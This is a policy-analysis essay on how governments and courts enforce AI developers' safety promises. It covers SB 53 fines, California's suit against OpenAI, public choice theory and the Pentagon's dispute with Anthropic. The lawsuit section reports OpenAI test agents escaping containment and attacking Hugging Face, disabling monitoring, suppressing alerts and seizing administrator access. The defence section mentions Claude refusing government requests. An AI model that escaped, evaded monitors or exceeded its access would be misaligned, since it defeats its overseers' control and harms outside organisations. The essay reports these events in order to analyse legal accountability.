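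Even the EU's maximum fine might not deter Larch. If its sales are $2 billion a year, 3% is $60 million, and a 20% chance of paying that is an expected fine of $12 million. A percentage fine grows with a company's sales, but the gain from an early release often does too. If releasing a month early raised OpenAI's revenue for that month by 10%, it would take in an extra $583 million. Ignoring costs, the $2.1 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 28%.

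Several violations can add up to a larger penalty, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count them. Larch's missing monitor and its false report would probably count as two violations, for a maximum of $2 million, though the state might argue that each day of the release was another. A bill by two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would settle this by allowing up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The maximum for a single violation lasting all 30 days of June would be $7.5 million, still far below Larch's gain.

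General consumer law can produce much larger total penalties. California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its suit against OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, misleading 16,000 customers would cost Larch its $40 million. California courts have counted this way before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleadingly marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The state would have to show that Larch's statements reached those customers, which is easier with an advertisement than with a long technical document.

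A court order can reduce the gain from a breach. If a judge made Larch withdraw the model on 11 June, Larch would get only ten of its 30 extra days and about $13 million of the $40 million. An order before the release would prevent any gain. But courts need evidence and time, and Larch's breach would last only a month. Orders are more useful against a company that intends to keep offering its model without the safeguard.

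A court can also make a company give up its profits from the breach, which California is seeking from OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This alone wouldn't deter Larch, because with a 20% chance of having to return $40 million, it still expects to keep $32 million. Adding other penalties helps but can still fall short. Suppose a successful case would cost Larch $1 million in California, $60 million in Europe and the $40 million it gained. A 20% chance of losing $101 million is an expected loss of about $20 million, half of what would deter it.

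Lost trust could supply the other half. Customers can leave as soon as the breach comes to light, before any court rules, so the relevant figure is the 50% chance of discovery. Larch would wait for the monitor if it expected discovery to cost it another $40 million, or 2% of a year's sales. A lawsuit could make that loss more likely by forcing Larch to produce documents showing what its managers knew. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The example still shows that a regulator can gain more by improving its chance of finding a breach than by raising a fine it rarely collects. If the breach were certain to come to light, and nothing else changed, the expected legal cost would double to about $40 million, enough to deter Larch even if it lost no customers.

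### Do these penalties reward vague rules?

If a state punishes companies for breaking their own rules, a company can protect itself by writing rules that are hard to break. Under SB 53, Larch owes a fine if it promises a working monitor and doesn't have one. A rival that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could release an equally dangerous model and probably owe nothing. The law would then penalise the company that told the public more. Anthropic and xAI have already replaced some specific promises with vaguer ones, although neither has said it did so to avoid fines.

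New York dropped a requirement that would have ruled out vague commitments. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis written before the final amendment, lists a duty to state requirements with "sufficient specificity to allow ready determination of whether requirements were followed". A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have failed that test. The amended text requires only a description "in detail", and a company can describe a discretionary process in detail without committing itself to any result.

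The opposing argument is that even a precise promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Before SB 53, a careless developer could copy a careful one's framework word for word without penalty, and customers couldn't tell the two apart. A penalty makes copying expensive for a company that doesn't intend to follow the framework. A hospital choosing between Larch and its rival then has a reason to trust the company that accepted a specific duty, which may win Larch the contract.

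Vague wording also has legal risks. If criminals used the rival's model to shut down a hospital, a judge would decide what "appropriate" meant, knowing the damage and hearing expert witnesses explain what other developers had done. With a clear rule, the company would at least have known in advance what it had to do. And vague wording doesn't protect a company whose more confident public statements are misleading.

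A maximum fine of $1 million is also too small to explain much of the vagueness in companies' policies by itself. A company that wouldn't delay a profitable model to avoid the fine probably wouldn't rewrite its whole policy to avoid it either. Fear of a deception suit, or of headlines about a broken law, explains the vagueness better. But being vague has almost no downside for a company under SB 53, so even a slight risk may lead its lawyers to prefer vague wording.

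The objection to California's law is therefore a good one, but it supports adding a minimum standard more than removing the penalty. Larch could leave its precise promise on its website and ignore it if there were no penalty. A minimum standard would require its rival to make a promise that someone could check. The EU comes closer to having such a standard, because the AI Office can find a company's safeguards inadequate whatever its framework allows. New York could move toward one without a new statute if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to define "in detail".

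## What has California's suit against OpenAI tested so far?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, this was the first state suit specifically over the cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported soon afterwards that no court had ruled on the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case is unlikely to have gone much further by early December. So far it has tested how much a state can find out about a developer, but not whether a court will hold the developer to its promises.

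### What California alleges

OpenAI accepts that in July hundreds of its agents left a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have prevented the attack and whether it had told the truth about its precautions.

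In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. He says the company removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. He also describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records, and says a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

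Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. He says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to Scripps News, he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

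### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

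Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But this doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a lab that advertises robust monitoring and monitors its models poorly misleads people even if every other lab monitors poorly too.

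The published reports are a better defense against the charge of secrecy, at least for the Hugging Face attack, because METR and Redwood Research told the public far more about it than SB 53 required. They help less with the other incidents, which the state's complaint about missing information is mainly about.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint described the 80 as "cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Outsiders can conclude that July wasn't an isolated event, but they can't tell how often control fails without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran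 and what it counted as losing control.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. He alleges that the company answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said in October that OpenAI would provide information about the attack, and now says it will keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold some material, such as legal advice or descriptions of flaws that other organisations haven't yet fixed, but no judge is known to have weighed such reasons.

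If Bonta's account is accurate, California learned less, despite its legal powers, than METR, which OpenAI had voluntarily given access. Expertise and timing explain part of the difference, but a company also has less reason to be open with someone who can fine it.

Bonta could have asked a court to enforce his subpoenas. A lawsuit gives him discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. So he may get his best evidence after suing. That delay is acceptable in a case about past conduct, but the evidence would come too late to help someone trying to stop Larch in the two weeks between the engineers' report and the release.

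### Why is there no separate claim under SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, whose core dates from 1933, and a nuisance statute from 1872. Neither claim is brought under SB 53 itself. This is surprising, because SB 53 penalises a developer for not following its own framework, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of not following its own policies. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use a breach of another statute to prove unfair competition.

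SB 53 doesn't fit the attack well, and the state said that it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. But this applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that could disable OpenAI's monitoring come closer to this description than the July attack does, but the state would still have to prove the greater risk.

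Following its framework and reporting incidents are separate duties, so OpenAI could have broken the framework without any reportable incident. But it could argue, as it might have over its misalignment safeguards, that rules for "large-scale internal deployment" don't cover a test. The "internal policies" in the complaint may also include security rules outside the framework, which SB 53 doesn't make binding. The Unfair Competition Law provides for both penalties and an order to change how a company tests its models, but SB 53 provides only for penalties.

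SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier AI, therefore seems to have been less useful than two much older laws when the first large incident came. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator that would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and this increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI seems to agree that SB 53 has gaps. It had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

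### What does California have to prove?

The Unfair Competition Law covers three kinds of conduct, and the state can win by proving any one of them. The table shows how a published limit could affect a claim based on each kind, as well as a public nuisance claim.

| Theory | What the state must show | How a published limit can hurt the developer | How it can help the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
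| Fraudulent practice | The company's statements were likely to deceive the public | The limit was precise, and the company wasn't keeping it | The text stated its exceptions openly |
| Unlawful practice | The company broke some other law | Another law, such as SB 53, makes the limit binding | The conduct fell outside the limit's wording |
| Unfair practice | On one common test, the harm outweighed the benefits | It shows which precautions the company itself thought necessary | The company took those precautions |
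| Public nuisance | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that many people share | It shows that the company knew of the danger | Keeping a sound limit is evidence of reasonable care |

Under the fraud theory, Bonta doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, so it matters less whether OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs or "missed" them. If the company promised constant oversight and its staff overlooked escaped agents for weeks, its oversight was worse than it had promised. OpenAI can reply that even robust monitoring sometimes fails. That defence would work better against a promise of "robust" monitoring than against a promise that a person would review every alert within an hour.

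Breaking an internal policy that nobody outside the company has read doesn't by itself deceive the public. It becomes evidence of deception if OpenAI told people it followed such policies, or if the policy shows that its managers thought more protection was needed while assuring the public that the existing protections were enough.

The closest precedent is a suit against Nike, which in the 1990s answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters describing good working conditions. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the descriptions were false. Nike argued that its statements were part of a political debate and so deserved the strongest free-speech protection. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three, because the company had made factual claims about its own operations to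 an audience that included buyers. Nike settled for $1.5 million the following year, so no court decided whether its statements were true. The ruling helps Bonta where OpenAI described its own testing, but not where it predicted dangers or argued for new laws.

Unlike the fraud theory, the nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, California Attorney General Bonta said the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Coase wrote about disputes like this, in which one party's activity harms another, and Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI bear the cost.

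A nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and the July attack was mainly on one company, so Bonta relies on the other incidents and on the risk to everyone with a connected computer. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which Bonta traces back nearly a decade, could serve as similar evidence that it knew of the danger. But the attack on Hugging Face is over, while the lead paint was still on the walls when that case came to trial. OpenAI will probably argue that its new safeguards have removed the danger, and the state will have to show that they haven't.

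A developer that published no limits would face little risk under the fraud theory but could still lose a nuisance case, so nuisance law reduces the advantage of staying silent. A nuisance claim would be little use against Larch on 1 June, though, because a missing monitor that no criminal has yet exploited is hard to present as an injury to the community. A case based on the false promise on Larch's website would be stronger.

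### What would California win?

California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, Engadget reports. The state also wants the company to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties. The penalties would be $2,500 per violation and would apply separately to the OpenAI Foundation and the company, according to IBTimes UK.

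The total penalty depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together if the court counted 80 losses of control against each. If it counted a million misled customers, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. Judges can set a lower amount per violation.

A court order might matter more than the money, because OpenAI couldn't amend it the way it amends its framework. But the judge would have to decide what adequate monitoring is, and no agreed standard exists. An order that required only "reasonable safeguards" would be as easy to satisfy as a vague framework. Intentionally violating an order under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing misconduct counts as a separate violation, so the court's power to punish contempt would be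 a more serious threat than the penalty.

Bonta already has one enforceable agreement with the Foundation, from the 2025 restructuring, though neither of his claims is for a breach of it. If the two sides settle this case, OpenAI could accept more detailed duties without admitting wrongdoing. That might protect the public sooner than a trial would. But, like Nike's settlement, it would leave the legal question undecided, and other developers would have no ruling on when a safety promise becomes a deception.

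### Other governments

In August, before California sued, a coalition of attorneys general from other states responded to the attack by demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But the suits other states have filed are mainly about what ChatGPT tells its users.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction and parental controls, but Florida considers them inadequate.

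The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. As chief executive, Altman decides on OpenAI's releases, but a fine on the company falls on its shareholders. Personal liability would put some of the cost on him. It might also make a chief executive careful about what he writes down, which would make later cases harder to prove.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately, though they share lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical. OpenAI could therefore win in Kansas and lose in Iowa, or end up under several different orders about the same product. Inconsistent rulings would be expensive for OpenAI, but separate filing also means that one unsympathetic judge can't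 end all the suits.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. An inquiry isn't an accusation and may end without a case. But the commission can compare several developers' promises with their conduct, which would answer Pusateri's objection that California singled out one company.

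### Who else can sue?

Kasky couldn't bring his case against Nike today, because he claimed no loss of his own. In 2004, California's voters changed the Unfair Competition Law so that private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A hospital that paid Larch extra because of its promised monitor would meet that requirement, but being alarmed by the missing monitor wouldn't be enough. In a deception case, the hospital, unlike the attorney general, would also have to show that it relied on the promise.

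This rule is an obstacle for the advocacy groups that want courts to freeze AI development. In November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX in San Francisco. Mint reports that the groups want an order under California's unfair-practices laws to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The groups may be able to meet the first requirement, which is to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna over a policy that threatened the association's mission, because the court counted the time its staff spent responding as such a loss.

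The groups will find it harder to win the order they want. A judge who makes OpenAI keep a promise can start from OpenAI's words, but no developer has promised to stop building new models. The groups cite warnings by industry leaders, which show that the companies take the danger seriously but not that building the next model is illegal.

People injured by a chatbot's user can sue the developer for negligence without relying on any promise it made. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman on 2 September. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The plaintiffs have to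 show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, and courts seldom require a business to protect strangers from its customers.

Another case shows how enforcing a usage policy can create evidence for such a duty. A woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that the next day human reviewers looked at the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and restored it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she also accuses the company of failing to warn the people named in his chats.

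In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and it has far more users than any therapist has patients. But if Doe's account is true, OpenAI's staff had read about specific targets. A company that never checked for dangerous users would know less and might be harder to sue, so holding companies liable only for dangers they knew about would discourage them from checking. Courts could avoid this by also asking whether a reasonable company would have checked.

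Investors have a narrower route, because under federal securities law they must show that a company misled them about something important, knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected such a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive, Mark Hurd, had broken the ethics code he publicly championed. The court ruled that the code was a statement of aspirations, not a claim that everyone was following it. A developer could make the same argument about safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It would have a much weaker defence if it had told investors that a model had passed a numerical test that the model had failed.

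## Do governments enforce for the public or for themselves?

Public authorities can sue a developer over a broken limit, but they don't have to. Bonta could take OpenAI to trial, settle cheaply or drop the case, and his choice will affect his career and a state budget that relies heavily on technology companies. Public choice, a branch of economics, studies how officials, voters and lobbies pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. It gives reasons to expect that governments will enforce developers' limits only when this suits officials or the industry.

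### How a few companies can outlobby millions of people

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), one of the founding works of public choice, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that people have much the same motives when they govern as when they shop. Many economists had assumed that people pursue their own interests when they shop and the common good when they govern. Buchanan and Tullock didn't think officials were always selfish, but they wanted rules that would still work if officials were.

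They then asked how many people should have to agree before a government acts. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that those deciding are likely to impose on everyone else, because more of the people affected have a say, but it also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best number is the one that minimizes the total of that harm and effort. If a model might cause a disaster tomorrow, delay is dangerous and the number should be small, but an official who can act alone can also act in his own interest.

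Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups defend their interests better than others. When a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group gains, including members who paid nothing. A member will pay for the whole campaign only if sV > C, where V is the group's total gain, s is that member's share of it and C is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose California considers a bill that would make five developers, including Larch, prove that their safeguards work before each release. The bill would cost each developer $40 million, or $200 million in all. It would save each of the state's 39 million residents $10 in fraud and disruption, or $390 million in all, so it is worth passing. Either side can shift the bill's chances by 50 percentage points with a $5 million campaign.

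Defeating the bill is worth $40 million to Larch, so a 50-point shift is worth $20 million. Larch would pay for the campaign alone even if the other four gave nothing. The same shift is worth $5 to a resident. Thirteen cents from each resident would pay for a campaign, but no single person's thirteen cents would decide whether it happened, so each does better by keeping the money. Even a ten-minute letter to a legislator takes $5 worth of a resident's time if she values it at $30 an hour, so the letter would need to have as much effect as the entire campaign for her to break even.

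George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can do things for companies that they can't legally do themselves, such as keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Economists call it capture when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to check.

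If these arguments apply to AI, the rules are likely to favour established developers, and enforcement is likely to be weak where a government depends on the industry for money. Officials are also likely to pressure developers whose limits interfere with what they want to do.

### Do the rules favour established developers?

Developers have sometimes asked for the kind of rule Stigler described. In May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new federal agency license the most capable models. A company that already had lawyers and a safety team would get a licence more easily than a newcomer. The antitrust waiver and compulsory waiting period that Amodei has suggested could also help companies that are already ahead.

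But the United States hasn't adopted licensing, and the state laws that passed mostly burden the leading developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can release a frontier model in California without publishing a safety framework. Compulsory audits are a more plausible barrier, since their cost doesn't fall with company size. A $1 million audit is about 0.0014% of OpenAI's reported revenue and 2% of the revenue of a company just above the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold. But the smaller company is covered only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so it could probably afford the audit.

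Developers have worked harder to weaken rules than to obtain them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with a federal body. That August, it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a similar federal agreement. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both ended up weaker than their earlier versions, with maximum fines a tenth as large.

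Olson's argument predicts this better than Stigler's, because the industry got weaker rules more than it got protection from newcomers. Lobbying may not fully explain the weaker rules, since after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, even a legislator who cared only about safety might have settled for a modest bill he would sign.

Developers also lobby against one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules and has more than $100 million to spend. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Olson's condition allows for this, because a company with enough at stake can pay for a campaign on either side.

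A developer can have selfish reasons to want a rule that is good for the public. If Larch already pays for a monitor and outside evaluators, a law that makes Alder pay for them too removes Alder's cost advantage. OpenAI was already spending more on its own controls when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, and it may have reasoned this way. Legislators should judge such a proposal by whether it makes releases safer, and check whether the sponsor drafted it so that only the sponsor can easily comply.

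### California's tax revenue

California depends on a small number of rich taxpayers, many of whom own shares in technology companies. Income tax supplies roughly two-thirds of the state's general revenue, and the richest 1% usually pay between 40% and 50% of that tax. In November 2025, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office warned that much of the recent growth in income tax revenue came from a stock market lifted by enthusiasm for AI and might not last.

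A single developer can matter to California's budget. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. If they had all owed the state's top tax rate of 13.3% on the full amount, California would have collected about $880 million. The real figure must have been lower, but even a tenth of $880 million would be 88 times the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

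This dependence seems to have influenced officials. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When Bonta announced his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, though staying and paying taxes there has little to do with whether a nonprofit controls OpenAI's safety decisions.

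Yet Bonta sued OpenAI a year later. One reason may be that California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. If OpenAI moved to Texas, the governor and legislature would have to fill the budget gap, while Bonta could still tell voters he had stood up to a powerful company. California's financial stake has therefore affected the laws it passed more than whether its attorney general used them. He might still settle for terms that cost OpenAI little, which would fit the prediction better.

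### Should Washington override the states?

Developers that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatening to withhold some of their broadband grants. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still has to persuade a court or Congress to do so.

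There is a reasonable case for one national law, because a model released in California reaches every state and companies would otherwise have to hire lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. But Olson's arithmetic suggests that developers also like the idea because one campaign in Washington is cheaper than fifty in state capitals. If they win a weak federal law that replaces every state law, they no longer need to campaign in each state.

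State officials have their own stake in this dispute because pre-emption would take away their power. Forty attorneys general, from both parties, signed a letter against the ten-year ban. They may have been protecting their offices, their residents or both. The text of a federal law is a better guide to its merits than its supporters' motives. Trahan now proposes that Congress set a minimum and let states go further. That would mean some extra paperwork for companies, but if a developer captured the federal regulator, California could still enforce its own rules against that developer.

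### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The clearest example of officials pressing a developer to drop a limit concerns Anthropic's usage policy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser policy than it gave ordinary customers, letting them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself.

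According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. For a long time the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, didn't treat the bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

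In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

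Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, observed that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

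Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and commented that they were "very close".

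Losing the Pentagon's business would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million under that agreement. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much.

### Two courts disagree

Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic sued in two places. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
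|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | A designation under a 2010 defence statute, and the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
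| Procedure | The government should have heard Anthropic first, and it skipped steps the statute requires | Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won, and the court blocked the designation and the bans | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

Lin found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued mainly that it couldn't trust the company.

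The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to how Anthropic trains its models in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which it decided by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, it could train Claude to refuse others that the military needs. Under the 2018 act, a supplier that "manipulates" a product can be a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted such training as manipulation regardless of Anthropic's motive.

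Katsas relied on two kinds of incident. Claude had refused requests from government users, and Anthropic had questioned whether its contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had found neither persuasive. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon, before it acted, that he did not object to the operation.

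The incidents do look like weak evidence for declaring a company a security risk, though the majority's worry about future models is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, but a test could miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes the department's fear that soldiers could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation.

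Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the act to address sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

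Both rulings remain in force because they concern different statutes. The California injunction still blocks the wider measures, while the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

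Such requests usually fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court. Morse (2026) is more confident in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

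### Should a vendor be able to limit an army?

The best argument for the government is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. If every supplier could add its own limits, what the army may do would depend on which company had won the contract. Today's limits concern surveillance and autonomous weapons. Another company might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan, because its owner did business in China. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military can't do without. (Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. case.)

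This is a strong argument for buying from someone else. Thayer accepts that a company must run that risk, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument could also justify a law defining what military suppliers may refuse. But it doesn't justify barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts, and Lin found that no statute allowed Hegseth to do that.

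The argument also depends on "lawful" being a good enough standard. Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. If an agency can legally buy location records, shopping histories and social media posts, a few analysts could use them to examine only a few people, but an AI model could compile a file on every adult in the country. Congress may eventually restrict this, but the officials who benefit from the gap in the law have little reason to ask it to. Public choice is most persuasive here, because the government is both the customer that the limit restrains and the authority that would normally enforce limits on customers.

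### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against using AI alone to make certain high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract excerpts it published let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and they define the limits mostly by reference to existing law and policy.

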